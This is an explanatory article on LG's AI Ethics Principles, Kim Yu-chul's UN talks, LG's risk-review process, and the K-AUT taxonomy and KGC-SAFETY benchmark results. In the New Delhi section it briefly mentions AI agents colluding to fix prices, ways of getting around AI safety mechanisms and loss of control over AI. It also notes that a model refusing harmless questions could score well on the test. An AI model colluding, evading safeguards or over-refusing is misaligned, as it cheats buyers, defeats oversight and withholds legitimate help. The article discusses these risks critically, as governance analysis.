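# Kim Yu-chul's public account of the LG AI Ethics Principles

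## What LG announced in 2022, and Kim's part in it

The LG AI Ethics Principles are five values that LG Group, a South Korean conglomerate, published on 24 August 2022 for all its staff who develop or use artificial intelligence. The values are humanity, fairness, safety, accountability and transparency. LG AI Research, the group's central AI laboratory, wrote the principles and runs the bodies that apply them. Kim Yu-chul (김유철) is the laboratory's head of strategy and is in charge of its AI ethics governance.

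LG Group was South Korea's fourth-largest conglomerate at the time, according to Sungsu Bae (2022) in *LG unveils AI ethics principles focusing on respect to humans*. It is made up of separate companies, called affiliates, each with its own board. The group's executive appointments for 2027 went through each affiliate's board, as Park Ji-eun (2026) reported in *LG그룹, AI·기술인재 전진배치…구광모 '인재경영' 인사에 반영*. A rule for "all LG staff" has to be meaningful at every affiliate, though their businesses differ. LG Electronics makes home appliances, LG Energy Solution makes electric car batteries, LG Chem makes petrochemicals, LG Uplus runs a telephone network, and HSAD is an advertising agency.

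LG founded the laboratory in December 2020 to do AI research for the whole group. It builds EXAONE, a family of foundation models (large general-purpose AI models). Its parent is the LG Management Development Institute (LG경영개발원), as Jang Yu-mi (2026) noted in *LG AI연구원, 엑사원·피지컬 AI 전문가 임원 발탁…인재 확보전 대응*. The laboratory is therefore part of one LG company but wrote a standard for the employees of all the others.

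### Kim's post

The fullest public description of Kim's job is a speaker biography on the events site of the UN Global Compact, the United Nations' initiative for responsible business. According to the biography, Kim has been head of strategy since 2021, responsible for the research portfolio, strategic partnerships and AI ethics governance. In the governance role, he "led the release" of the principles and set up the AI Risk Management Process, a procedure for catching ethical problems in AI projects.

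The biography is unsigned, and its closing sentence describes what LG will continue to do, as a press office would, so it is best read as LG's account of Kim. The UN Global Compact repeats the text word for word on a second speaker page, which is not independent evidence. Leading a release also doesn't necessarily include choosing the five values or drafting the sentences under them. Kim may have done both, but the biography does not say so.

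Kim's title varies between sources. LG AI Research called him "leader of X-unit" in English when it signed a letter of intent on AI ethics with UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, in November 2023. The Korean release about the same ceremony, from LG (2023), gives his title as 부문장, "division head". LG's *‘유네스코 AI 윤리 글로벌 포럼’에 국내 기업 유일 참가* (2024), from three months later, gives it as 전략부문장, "head of the strategy division", as does a release from LG (2024) that May. X-unit was probably an English label for the division he already ran, since according to his biography he was in charge of strategy from 2021, but LG did not explain the name.

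Nothing suggests that he has since changed jobs. LG made its annual executive appointments on 19 November 2026. Jang reported that two researchers at LG AI Research were promoted to executive, Kim Yi-reun, who heads the EXAONE Lab, and Kang Byung-jun of the Physical Intelligence Lab. Nam Joo-hyun came from LG Energy Solution to run personnel. Kim Yu-chul appears in neither Jang's report nor Park Ji-eun's same-day summary of the parent institute's appointments, *하범종 LG 사장, LG경영개발원장 내정…그룹 감사·경영진단 총괄* (2026). This is weak evidence, because such reports cover people who move or are promoted, not those who stay put. LG AI Research's *A New Benchmark for Trust at the India AI Summit*, from February 2026, is the last dated page to give his post, and it lists him as head of strategy.

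Readers can easily credit Kim Yu-chul with other people's words, partly because his surname is so common. Myoungshin Kim is a different person, the laboratory's principal policy officer for AI ethics. Myoungshin Kim and a colleague, Soyoung An, helped write the laboratory's first yearly report on the principles, and both speak at length in LG AI Research's *Why AI Ethicists Constantly Challenge*.

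Evidence about Kim and the principles comes in three kinds. Company documents, such as press releases and the text of the principles, show what LG promised and how it worded those promises. Most name no author, so they cannot show what Kim thinks. Kim's reported statements show how he explains the principles, though often in a paraphrase by LG or a reporter. Records of implementation, such as counts of projects reviewed and risks found, can show whether anyone acted on the promises, but LG AI Research compiles the main ones itself.

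The only records of the launch are company documents and press reports, and none of them names Kim. In its release, LG quoted Kyunghoon Bae, then head of the laboratory, who said that people's judgement of AI would depend on how they regard and use it. In the press, Sungsu Bae quoted a speaker identified only as "a group official". Attributing that quote to Kim would be a guess.

### The five principles

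Each of the five principles begins with two short commitments, followed by a few sentences on an older LG value and how LG will act on it in AI. The full Korean text is on LG AI Research's website. LG AI Research published an English version of the ten commitments with the launch, in *LG Presents ‘AI Ethics Principles’ for Trustworthy AI Research*, and a revised English text in its *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics 2025* (2026). The three texts do not always match, and some of the differences change what LG has promised.

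The first principle, Humanity, is 인간존중 in Korean, literally "respect for people". The same word appears in one of LG's two management maxims, 인간존중의 경영, "management that respects people", so a Korean employee would recognise the principle as an old company maxim applied to software. This connection is not apparent in the English name. Under the principle, LG AI is to benefit people and society and is not to violate people's rights. LG (2022) gave autonomy and dignity as examples of those rights in the Korean launch release. In practice, the principle would require checking both whether a project benefits anyone and whether it violates people's rights, and a benefit would not excuse a violation.

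The 2022 English version has "does not violate human rights". By February 2026 the English had become "respects human rights". Respecting rights can require more than not violating them, such as looking for harm a company has not yet noticed, but the new wording is also vaguer, and a breach would be harder to identify. The Korean edition of the same 2026 report, LG AI Research's *2025 LG AI 윤리 책무성 보고서* (2026), keeps the old sentence, so LG changed only the translation and not its policy.

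Fairness (공정성) commits LG AI to respect human diversity, work fairly and not discriminate unjustly on the basis of personal characteristics such as gender, age and disability. The older value here is Jeong-Do Management (정도경영, roughly "management by the right way"), LG's code of business conduct. In the fairness entry, LG AI Research describes it as respecting each person's character and diversity, offering equal opportunity and guaranteeing fair treatment. In the transparency entry, it adds honesty and open dealing according to principles and standards. LG gives the same name to the task force that carries out audits and management reviews across the group, as Park reported. An appointments list from LG (2023) places that task force in the same parent institute as the AI laboratory. Neither the launch releases nor the principles give the auditors any role in AI.

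Fairness requires someone to write down a standard that matches society's own and then test systems against it. LG's nearest example is the hate-speech detector that the laboratory was working on in 2022. The idea came from malicious online comments, and the detector was meant to keep customers from encountering hateful or discriminatory language when using services such as a customer-service chatbot. It was meant to consider the context of a sentence as well as its words. A list of banned words would let through an insult made of ordinary words and block a customer who quotes a slur to complain about it. LG did not assign the detector to any one principle, and it would serve the principle of humanity about as well as fairness. It also covers only what a chatbot says, so it would do nothing about a system that rejects older applicants in polite language.

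The Korean commitment is that LG AI "does not" discriminate unjustly, while the English uses the weaker "avoids". In the explanatory sentences, the English is stronger. LG will "make efforts" to prevent such discrimination in the Korean, but is "committed to preventing" it in the later English. Both versions rule out only unjust differences in treatment, and the standard that LG promises to write would have to define which differences are unjust.

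Safety (안전성) is based on LG's reputation for quality, the idea that good products and services keep customers' trust. LG AI is to work safely and robustly, and to predict potential risks and respond to them. In the Korean launch release, LG went further and promised continuously running verification systems of a global standard. The standing text has only a "high level" of safety checking, with continuous assessment of potential risks. The English wording has also changed, from "predicts" in 2022 to "measures" in the 2026 report, while the Korean still uses the word for predicting (예측). A team can measure how often a released chatbot gives a dangerous answer, but to predict one, it must imagine the question before a customer asks it.

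LG bases accountability (책임성) on what it calls working with a sense of ownership, and on its responsibility to customers and society. The translation matters most for this principle because it changes who makes the commitments. In Korean, the unstated subject is the company, which commits to making clear the roles and responsibilities of the organisations and employees who develop and use LG AI, and to taking full responsibility so that LG AI can work as intended. In English, the subject of every commitment is "LG AI", so read literally, the software defines who is accountable for it and "strives" to fulfil a responsibility of its own. The Korean is therefore the better guide for an employee who wants to know whose job it is to fix a faulty model.

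The same sentence contains a second slip. In the Korean, AI should work "as intended" (의도된 대로), with no mention of whose intention. An engineer would naturally read this as the purpose for which LG built and checked the system. In the English, AI should operate "in line with the intention of the human", but several humans may have different intentions. If a customer tries to get a chatbot to write abuse about a neighbour and the filter blocks it, the system has worked as intended, but it has followed the intention of "the human" only if that means the developer rather than the customer. The English phrase has the merit of putting people above machines, but the Korean is a better test of whether a product works.

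In the Korean text, LG also pledges to set up and manage verification procedures so that its AI works as intended. The 2026 English text leaves out this pledge. It was the part of the accountability section that an outsider could most easily have checked, by asking to see the procedures.

Transparency (투명성) also goes back to Jeong-Do Management, specifically its demand for honest work by known standards. It commits LG to communicating so that customers can understand and trust the results its AI produces, and to managing algorithms and data transparently, according to principles and standards. In the English version, customers are to understand "how AI works", which is different from understanding a result. A factory operator, for example, needs to know why a particular part was rejected, but not how neural networks work.

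LG gives the example of automated inspection, in which AI examines an image of a product and judges whether it is defective. With explainable AI (AI built to show people the basis for a result and the cause of an error), the system would also tell the operator why. The operator could then check the reason against the part and notice if the model had mistaken a shadow for a scratch. In 2022 the laboratory was applying the technique to demand forecasts with LG Electronics and LG Household & Health Care, and to a model for personalised cancer immunotherapy with LG Chem. In the website text, LG promises "explainable AI" (설명 가능한 AI). The same sentence in the Korean report of 2026 has "workable AI" (실행 가능한 AI), which is almost certainly a misprint, since the point of the sentence is that customers should understand.

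### One English word for two Korean ones

The English word "accountability" translates two different Korean words here. The fourth principle is 책임성, which is closer to "responsibility" and is mostly about who does what. The title of the Accountability Report, the laboratory's yearly public account of how it has carried out the principles, uses 책무성. LG AI Research defines 책무성 as going beyond a company's legal responsibility, so that the company acts responsibly and can explain how it reached its decisions.

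The laboratory seems to keep the two apart on purpose. Its Korean report uses 책무성 for "Accountability", one of the criteria of an AI ethics certificate from the IEEE, an international engineering body. The first Accountability Report appeared in January 2024. In *“Accountability Report on AI Ethics” Released, Highlighting a Year of Progress*, LG AI Research drew attention to the word "accountability" in the report's title and stressed that no law had required the activities it described. The fourth principle obliges LG to sort out responsibilities inside the company. LG voluntarily took on a duty to explain itself to the public later, in the report.

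### Why LG adopted them

LG's main stated reason for choosing the five values is its management philosophy. It wrote in 2022 that it had two maxims in mind, "creating value for customers" and "management that respects people", together with the values that trustworthy AI needs. The unnamed official gave Sungsu Bae the same two maxims in nearly the same words, which confirms LG's stated reason without adding to it.

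The philosophy explains the wording of the principles better than it explains why LG chose them. Fairness and transparency were already common principles in AI ethics. UNESCO's member states had included both in the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI they adopted nine months earlier, and the South Korean government had published its own guidelines in December 2020. Neither launch release mentions either document, and the laboratory only began comparing its work with them in the first Accountability Report. It would be a coincidence if a company starting from customer value and respect for people had arrived at the same five principles independently.

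Customer trust, the second reason, runs through the whole text. LG ties safety to customers' confidence in its products, and it wants algorithms and data managed so that customers have no cause for suspicion. This commercial motive is believable for a group that sells appliances and telephone contracts and, as Sungsu Bae reported, was counting on AI for its long-term growth. It fits less well with the promise about rights. In a February 2024 release, LG argued that its principles touch on the human rights UNESCO cares about because they ask AI to bring positive value to "customers, that is, humanity". But someone whose photograph ends up in a training set, or whose job application a model sorts, may never have bought anything from LG, and a rule about rights is meant to protect that person too.

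The third reason is ESG, the environmental, social and governance policy by which companies report on their conduct to investors and the public. Both launch releases open with it, and the English one calls the principles "a significant step forward". Neither specifies which ESG goal the principles serve or how to measure progress towards it. ESG explains why LG made an announcement more than it explains anything in the text.

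### A standard that is not a regulation

In the Korean release, LG calls the principles a standard of right conduct and judgement that every employee who develops or uses AI must keep (지켜야 할). A few lines later, LG gives an assurance that they are not a means of regulation or discipline that harms the autonomy of research. The English release softens the first statement, calling the principles "the basis for right action and value judgment" without using "must". Kim's biography, however, says employees "must adhere to" them.

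A rule that everyone must keep can still, up to a point, avoid regulating them. The assurance is about how LG planned to carry out the principles, and the Korean can mean that LG would avoid only the sort of regulation that damages research. A standard can also set a goal without dictating the method. Under the transparency principle, a team must make its results understandable to customers but can choose how. Some of the wording is also loose, since LG promises in the Korean text only to make efforts on discrimination and explainable AI.

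A principle can conflict with a research plan. Suppose the most accurate model for choosing a cancer treatment is one that nobody can explain. LG itself called explainable AI essential in medicine, law and finance. The transparency principle is only advice if the team may use the model anyway; otherwise it regulates the research, despite the promise in the press release. The prohibition on violating people's rights leaves even less room for exceptions, because it isn't qualified by the word "efforts".

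The launch documents do not settle such a case. In them, LG announced a task force at the laboratory to train staff and check research and development for ethical problems in advance, and an AI Ethics Working Group of ten affiliates to discuss the larger issues. The documents do not specify whether the task force could stop a project, or what would happen to an employee who ignored its findings. The laboratory, LG AI Research, has since filled part of this gap for its own projects. By the 2026 report, it had an AI Ethics Committee of executives that made the final decision on ethical questions, a role very like a regulator's for the laboratory's researchers.

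## How Kim has explained the principles in public

Kim's recorded appearances on AI ethics start in November 2023, fifteen months after LG published the principles, and nearly all were with UN bodies. Few direct quotations from them survive. LG usually summarised his remarks in a sentence or two, and sometimes recorded only that he attended.

The first occasion was the signing of the letter of intent with UNESCO in Seoul. According to a photo caption in LG AI Research's account, Kim explained EXAONE at the ceremony, while the quotations in the account come from Kyunghoon Bae and a UNESCO director. As far as the record shows, Kim's first contribution was to present a product. The letter included a plan for online courses on AI ethics, which later became one of his main subjects.

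### Kranj and the AI Risk Management Process

At UNESCO's Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, held in Kranj, Slovenia, on 5 and 6 February 2024, Kim first explained how LG applies the principles. In LG AI Research's (2024) paraphrase of his talk, he presented the AI Risk Management Process as "a prime example of the AI ethics principles" and drew on the experience of bringing together technical researchers, business managers and ethicists. He also introduced the first Accountability Report and plans for a UNESCO course for professionals. In the paraphrase in LG's Korean release, he shared the company's experience of managing risk throughout an AI system's life, from research to disposal. The quotation about the side effects of AI that closes the release is from an unnamed LG official, not Kim.

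There is no record of why Kim chose the process as his example, but the setting suggests a reason. Speakers at the forum kept returning to how principles are put into practice, according to LG AI Research, and UNESCO had invited companies because they are the ones that do this. UNESCO's members had already agreed on values much like LG's, so listing LG's five would have added little, but another company could copy a procedure. The process was also Kim's own work, if his official biography is right that he set it up and runs it.

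LG AI Research described the process in three steps and at that time applied it only to selected projects. To see how the steps fit together, suppose an LG company wants a model that reads customers' written repair requests and puts the urgent ones first.

In step one, various experts review the project for possible ethical problems. A researcher notices that the training messages contain names and addresses. A business manager knows that older customers often write short, vague messages, which the model may rank too low. An ethicist asks what happens if a dangerous fault ends up at the bottom of the queue. Each notices a problem the other two could easily miss, which supports Kim's point about combining their perspectives. However, all three work for the company, and the review includes no customers waiting for a repair.

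In step two, the team rates each problem by "potential risk" and "difficulty to resolve" to decide which to tackle first. The names are easy to remove. The dangerous fault is serious but fairly easy to resolve, since the team can send every message that mentions smoke or gas to a person. The ranking of older customers is serious and hard to resolve, because the team needs new data and a way to measure the problem. LG AI Research has not explained how the two ratings combine. The team could postpone a hard problem to fix several easy ones first, or tackle it first because it needs an early start. The same ratings would justify either choice, so the order depends a good deal on who does the ranking.

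Step three is a final check that the team has dealt with the problems and documented what it did. Someone would test whether messages about smoke reach a person, confirm that the names are gone, and file the results. But it is unclear whether this check can block the model's release if older customers still wait longer than everyone else.

Kim also signed a joint declaration at Kranj on behalf of LG AI Research, one of eight companies that promised to work with UNESCO on AI ethics. LG AI Research summarised the pledge as taking practical steps to minimise AI's risks and maximise its benefits. It also recalled that LG signed in Korean while the other signatories signed in English. The pledge is general, so it commits the company to much less than the process Kim had just described.

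### New York and Geneva

In May 2024 Kim attended the signing, again in Seoul, of a fuller agreement on the UNESCO course. LG AI Research's *LG and UNESCO to Create an AI Ethics Platform Together* quotes others but not him.

Kim was due to speak in New York that September. Asia Business Daily's *LG AI Research Institute Selected as Ethics Certification Partner* announced that he "will present" a case study on managing risk from research to disposal, apparently the same subject as at Kranj. UN Global Compact's *Rights & Bytes* (2024), the listing for the 24 September session, names him among fifteen speakers in a two-hour slot, which would have left about eight minutes each. Both pages describe plans, so they don't establish that Kim gave the talk, and no account of his remarks has been found.

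Kim's first published quotations come from the UN Forum on Business and Human Rights in Geneva, where he spoke on 27 November 2024 in a session on buying and deploying AI. According to LG AI Research's *AI at the Center of the Global Human Rights Discussions*, he said it was important for technology companies and others to "protect human rights and prevent risks in the development and application of AI". He hoped the examples shared there would help people to "properly utilize AI technology, protect human rights, and reduce gaps". In his own words, Kim puts human rights first, though almost any company could say the same.

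LG AI Research calls the session a plenary, but UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Thirteenth session of the Forum on Business and Human Rights* (2025) lists it as a consultation, separate from the forum's two plenaries. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights (2024) was collecting material for a report that would cover governments and ordinary businesses that buy AI, but not technology companies' own development work. Kim was therefore addressing buyers as a supplier, which explains why he mentioned companies outside the technology industry. The agenda also included remedies for people harmed by such AI, which LG's account of his talk does not mention.

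Myoungshin Kim, the laboratory's policy officer, spoke at the same forum and asked international organisations for unified guidelines instead of separate ones. He also spoke for LG at UNESCO's next ethics forum, in Bangkok in June 2025, according to LG AI Research (2025). Kim Yu-chul's next recorded talk was in New Delhi.

### New Delhi and the Korean risk list

On 20 February 2026, Kim joined a panel hosted by UNESCO and the UN human rights office at the India AI Impact Summit. Reports differ on what he said there. Asia Business Daily reports that Kim unveiled K-AUT (Korea-Augmented Universal Taxonomy), the laboratory's list of AI risks, and quotes his explanation of it. Digital Today paraphrases the same explanation. LG AI Research says that the institute unveiled K-AUT and that Kim introduced the UNESCO course.

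Digital Watch's *AI That Empowers Safety Growth and Social Inclusion in Action* (2026) includes a summary of the panel and a machine transcript, which spells Kim's name "Yuchil Kim". The summary includes his remarks on the course, a data-compliance system and the yearly report. It doesn't mention K-AUT, though he may well have raised it. The two newspapers' wording is so similar that both probably worked from an LG press release, and the quotation may be a prepared statement. The English version is also an AI-assisted translation.

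In the quotation, Kim argues that universal human values, such as those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, are the foundation, but that some risks are "difficult to capture with universal principles alone". He says some of these risks come from Korea's particular law, society and culture, and others are future risks, such as collusion among several AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf) and ways of getting around AI safety mechanisms.

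The Universal Declaration leaves out Korean history because its drafters were writing for every country, and AI agents because nobody had built any in 1948. If two sellers' agents learn to keep prices high together, they cheat buyers in any country, and existing values are enough to condemn that. But testers lack a description of the behavior precise enough to test for it. Kim's argument for local knowledge is therefore strong for the Korean risks but has little to do with the future ones, which need good forecasting.

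LG AI Research published the details in its Accountability Report the day before the panel. K-AUT has 226 risks in four domains:

- Universal Human Values has 55 risks to life, dignity and basic rights, such as incitement to violence and violations of privacy.
- Social Safety has 75, including misinformation, religious conflict and help with crimes.
- Korean Sensitivity has 60, including distorted history, relations with North Korea, and conflicts between genders and generations. Its sources are the constitution, Korean law and established historical scholarship.
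- Future Risk has 36, such as loss of control over AI.

Each risk has five criteria, and an AI response that violates even one counts as "inappropriate". A chatbot could give an accurate and helpful history of the Korean War and still fail because of one sentence. The rule is easy to apply and prevents good passages from offsetting a bad one. It also gives a minor lapse the same label as a call to violence.

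In New Delhi, Kim also spoke about the UNESCO course. In Digital Watch's transcript, he says that practitioners struggle with the question "How do I actually apply this in my day-to-day work?" The course was due in May 2026. Lee Na-yeon (2026) reported in *LG-유네스코, 전 세계 무료 AI 윤리 강좌 선보인다* that LG and UNESCO launched it at an event in Seoul that July, with ten modules free on Coursera. The LG speaker she quoted was Lim Woo-hyung, the laboratory's co-head.

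### What a score of 96.1% can show

LG AI Research turned K-AUT into a test called KGC-SAFETY. It has 2,260 items, ten for each risk, ranging from simple questions to long conversations and deliberate attacks. The laboratory ran the test and published the results for its own model, K-EXAONE, and three other open-weight (downloadable) models from OpenAI (gpt-oss), DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen3).

| Domain | K-EXAONE | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-235B |
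|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Human Values | 97.5 | 94.6 | 76.0 | 71.1 |
| Social Safety | 96.9 | 96.9 | 77.5 | 70.1 |
| Korean Sensitivity | 94.3 | 86.3 | 71.0 | 63.5 |
| Future Risk | 95.0 | 90.3 | 62.5 | 54.7 |
| Total | 96.1 | 92.5 | 73.0 | 66.2 |

If every item counts equally, K-EXAONE failed about 90 of them. Its lead over OpenAI's model is largest on Korean Sensitivity, which fits Kim's argument that general standards miss local risks. But Korean Sensitivity is also K-EXAONE's weakest domain.

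K-EXAONE had an advantage, though, because LG's red teams (testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses) worked from the same 226 risks, and the laboratory used their findings to train EXAONE. The other companies had not trained their models on LG's list. The result is decent evidence that LG taught its model LG's standard, but much weaker evidence that the standard is a good one or that K-EXAONE would do as well on questions somebody else wrote. The Accountability Report puts the test under the heading "Independent Validation", while LG AI Research's *Proving Safety, Ensuring Trust* accurately calls it "in-house".

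The score has two other limits. A model that refused every question would probably do very well, so the score means little without a count of the harmless questions that K-EXAONE also refuses. The test also grades only a model's responses. It can detect a chatbot explaining how agents might collude, but it can't show whether several agents would collude when left to work together, so the score is almost no evidence about the future risk that Kim chose as his example.

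### Could local rules weaken universal ones?

Peggy Hicks, a director at the UN human rights office, moderated the New Delhi panel and welcomed LG's approach. According to Asia Business Daily, she said it rests on universal human rights while reflecting particular societies, and called this "exactly the direction we are aiming for". She also wanted companies to turn principles into practical tools and share them. In her reported remarks, she praised the method but did not assess the 226 risks or the score.

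Others on the panel supported the general idea. Hector de Rivoire of Microsoft described safety tests that his company builds with Indian communities, because tests translated from English lose local meaning. Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador to the UN, was more worried about countries taking different approaches, which he said raises costs and weakens trust.

LG designed the Korean section so that another country could replace it with its own risks. This appears not to weaken universal standards. A single violation fails a response, so local criteria only add ways to fail, and no local custom can excuse incitement to violence.

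But people also have a universal right to receive information, and extra prohibitions can take it away. Suppose a government leaves the universal section unchanged but fills the local section with risks such as "insulting the head of state". A truthful answer about police violence could then meet every universal criterion and still fail, and a company that used the list to train its model would train it to withhold such answers. Korea's constitution and historical scholarship are respectable sources for a local list, but every government can cite its own laws to justify its own list.

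LG AI Research says that K-AUT "complements rather than replaces" global standards. To guarantee that, K-AUT would need a rule that a response protected by universal rights cannot fail because of a local item. Kim's reported remarks include no such rule, and without one the replaceable section is safe only if nobody abuses it.

### Kim's statements beside the five principles

Kim has not gone through the five principles one by one in any reported remark, so matching his statements to them requires interpretation.

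Kim gives safety the most attention. The process he presented at Kranj and the risk list he explained in New Delhi are both ways of predicting harm, which the Korean text of the safety principle promises. He gives humanity the next most attention. In Geneva he spoke about human rights, and he chose the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a foundation.

Kim covers accountability and transparency only in part. Bringing researchers, managers and ethicists together settles who takes part in a review, but the accountability principle also includes a commitment to make clear who is responsible for what, which a joint discussion may not do. On transparency, he has promoted a public report and a course that shares LG's methods, both aimed at other professionals. The transparency principle is about customers who need to understand a result, and his reported remarks do not mention explaining results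 to them.

Kim has said the least about fairness. The closest he has come was saying in Geneva that he hoped to "reduce gaps", which probably refers to unequal access to AI's benefits rather than discrimination by gender, age or disability. K-AUT includes conflicts between genders and generations, but as topics on which a chatbot might say something inappropriate. The invented repair model could treat older customers unfairly by making them wait longest, without producing any offensive text.

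That project also shows how principles can conflict. To find out whether older customers wait longer, the team has to know customers' ages. LG said in its Kranj release that the laboratory anonymises all personal information in its training data. If that removes ages too, it protects customers' privacy but prevents the team from checking fairness. Kim has not said publicly which principle should take priority. His process ranks the problems in a project but not the principles behind them. K-AUT treats every criterion as absolute, so it does not rank them either. That can work for a chatbot, which can decline to answer, but a repair queue has to put some customers ahead of others.

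Kim also has not said on record what happens when a team breaks a principle. In New Delhi, Alex Walden of Google described executives reviewing a product's risks before launch, and de Rivoire described a Microsoft team that refers sensitive uses to an ethics committee. Digital Watch's summary of Kim's remarks includes no comparable step. The reports of his talks do not cover what LG would owe a customer whose urgent repair came too late, either.

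## How the principles are applied across LG's affiliates

At the launch in August 2022, LG announced the task force that would train staff and check research. The working group of ten affiliates was to follow by the end of the year. The laboratory would use what the two groups learned to write guidelines for each field of AI by 2023 and pass them on to the affiliates.

Both bodies were formed on schedule. The task force already existed at the launch, and according to The Asia Business Daily's *LG Partners with UNESCO to Collaborate on AI Ethics Implementation* (2023), LG also set up the working group in 2022.

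LG announced ten members for the group but named only nine. Six were manufacturers (LG Chem, LG Display, LG Household & Health Care, LG Electronics, LG Innotek and LG Energy Solution) and three were service companies (LG CNS, LG Uplus and LG HelloVision). Myoungshin Kim, the laboratory's policy officer, listed twelve affiliates in the slides *Ethical Issues Surrounding the Future of AI in Education* (2024). The other three are GIIR (advertising), D&O (leisure and property) and Farm Hannong (farm chemicals). At most one of these could have been the unnamed tenth member, so at least two were not in the group at the start. D&O also has uses for AI, and in 2025 it worked with the laboratory on a competition to forecast food and drink demand at a resort.

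Nothing public confirms that LG met the 2023 deadline for the guidelines, though it may have circulated some internally. In February 2024 LG wrote that the working group "develops and spreads" guidelines, but did not name a finished one. The Accountability Report of February 2026 describes the group's work as sharing news about regulation, comparing practices and looking for joint solutions.

The laboratory trains its new employees every quarter. LG Electronics did not make training in responsible AI compulsory for its staff in Korea until November 2025, more than three years after the launch of the principles.

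### Who decides

LG AI Research has three main ethics bodies of its own. The AI Ethics Committee makes the final decisions. The AI Ethics Office, staffed by specialists, runs the project reviews and training and coordinates with the affiliates. The AI Safety Task Force, launched in 2025, works on EXAONE and the laboratory's chatbot service. Its ethics staff set standards, its researchers build them into the models, and its service managers report risks that users might face. An earlier task force, from 2022, had a similar name but different duties, which the Ethics Office now handles.

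The affiliates meet in the AI Ethics Working Group, whose role LG AI Research describes as "consultation". An AI Council of senior technology officers from across LG sits above it on the organisation chart, but LG does not explain the council's powers. If LG Chem's ethics officer thought that an LG Electronics product treated older people unfairly, the officer could raise it at the quarterly meeting, but the published structure gives the working group no power to stop the product.

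The committee's membership may have changed. In February 2024 LG wrote that it included experts from inside and outside the company, in fields such as technology, law and policy. Two years later LG AI Research listed only "Internal Executives". The outsiders may have left, or they may always have advised while executives decided. LG has not explained the difference. It matters because an executive who has promised a product by a deadline has a reason to find its risks acceptable that an outside lawyer doesn't have.

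### The Accountability Reports

Most of the evidence on implementation comes from the laboratory's Accountability Reports of January 2024, February 2025 and February 2026. By the second report, the laboratory was reviewing every project instead of a selection and had added case studies from LG Electronics and LG Uplus, as The Asia Business Daily's *LG Presents AI Technology Enhancing Data Reliability at 'Paris AI Summit'* (2025) noted. The third report also includes case studies from both affiliates.

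The third report also has an index that matches its pages to UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. Some of the matches are weak. For the articles on gender, the index cites the LG principles, the K-AUT risk list and the project reviews, but the published results of those reviews include no figure on gender.

### What the impact assessments count

The project review is called the AI Ethical Impact Assessment. It seems to have grown out of the three-step process that Kim Yu-chul presented at Kranj, since the laboratory describes 2022 and 2023 as a pilot period. It has five stages:

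1. The team answers a survey about the project.
2. It describes specific risks.
3. It chooses a measure against each one.
4. It ranks the measures from P0 (most urgent) to P3 (optional), and gives each a deadline and a person in charge.
5. At the end of the project, it records whether it carried out each measure.

Myoungshin Kim's slides include sample questions, such as whether children, elderly people, people with disabilities or irregular workers are among those affected, and whether the data represent different groups and regions. Asking these questions would probably reveal the problem of older customers in the invented repair queue.

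The laboratory has linked the assessment to its project management system, so a team cannot move to the next stage until it has completed the assessment. No such requirement appears in public descriptions of the earlier process. But a team can complete the assessment without fixing every problem identified.

In 2024 the laboratory assessed more than 70 projects and found 229 risks, as it reported in LG AI Research's *Responsible AI* (2025). Data accounted for 46% of them, mainly copyright and the privacy of sensitive information. In 2025 it assessed about 60 projects and found 219 risks. It published the results as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

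| Type of risk | Found in 2025 | Measure carried out | Not carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 131 | 112 | 19 |
| System | 40 | 31 | 9 |
| Model | 28 | 23 | 5 |
| Stakeholders | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Total | 219 | 180 | 39 |

The most common data problem was that a dataset did not represent the people or situations the model would be used for. Most system risks involved unclear responsibilities, which rose from 8% to 14% of all risks. The laboratory attributes the rise to more work with outside partners. Stakeholder risks, mostly from projects that had not defined their end users, have the lowest completion rate, but there are only 20 of them, so a single case changes the rate by five percentage points.

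These figures cover LG AI Research's own projects. The Accountability Report has no comparable count for any affiliate, so a risk in an LG Electronics washing machine would be counted only if the laboratory had worked on the project.

The overall rate of 82%, up from 81% in 2024, measures whether teams did what they had planned. In the repair queue, adding more messages from older customers to the training data would count as done even if those customers still waited longer. The laboratory says 39 items remain open because projects were postponed or work was moved to later phases, and it has linked these items to future projects. It does not report how many of the items left open in 2024 were closed in 2025. The Asia Business Daily reported that LG had "identified and addressed" all 229 risks from 2024, but the laboratory wrote that "not all issues have been resolved".

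For copyright, the laboratory built EXAONE Nexus, an AI agent that traces a dataset to its original sources. It checked 2,852 datasets whose licences appeared to allow commercial use and found only 605 that LG could use to train commercial AI. In the laboratory's own comparison, Nexus traced sources with 81% accuracy and human lawyers with 64%. Lawyers still make the final judgement, which is sensible despite their lower score because tracing a text's source is a different task from deciding whether its use is lawful.

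### What staff think

LG AI Research surveyed its staff in 2023 and 2024. On average, they rated their own practice of the principles 3.8 in 2023 and 4.0 in 2024, apparently out of five. Their rating of the laboratory's practice rose from 3.8 to 4.2, and their rating of the need for AI ethics stayed at 4.6. The laboratory concluded that its assessments, seminars and reports were having "a tangible effect".

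The ratings are weak evidence for that. Staff knew their employer had just introduced a compulsory assessment, so they had reason to rate it higher whether or not the products improved. The laboratory's summary doesn't give the number of respondents, so the rise of 0.2 is hard to interpret. The ratings do show that staff saw a gap between what they believed and what they did.

In 2025 the laboratory replaced the survey with interviews of nine people, and it now plans a full survey only in even-numbered years. It chose the interviewees itself, but their answers were more informative than the survey averages. They asked whether the laboratory's ethics standards went further than the law requires, and some still saw safety and performance as a trade-off. Researchers who had done an assessment found some questions ambiguous. One employee hoped the assessment would become a practical tool "rather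 than just a formality to complete".

### LG Electronics

By February 2024, LG Electronics had a certificate for its AI management system. LG (2024) presented the certificate as proof of control over security, fairness, transparency and accountability. LG Electronics formed a company-wide task force on responsible AI that August and published a policy in February 2025. An AI Office now leads the work, and executives oversee it through an AI Committee.

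Since August 2025, LG Electronics has included a three-step check in its standard development process. Staff first classify a system as prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk or minimal-risk, following the European Union's AI Act. They then establish the company's legal role, such as provider or importer. Finally, they review the model, data, quality and terms of use against the rules for that class and role. LG Electronics says that it adapts the group's principles, but this check is mostly about what the law requires. That makes it concrete, but it may miss harms that no law covers yet.

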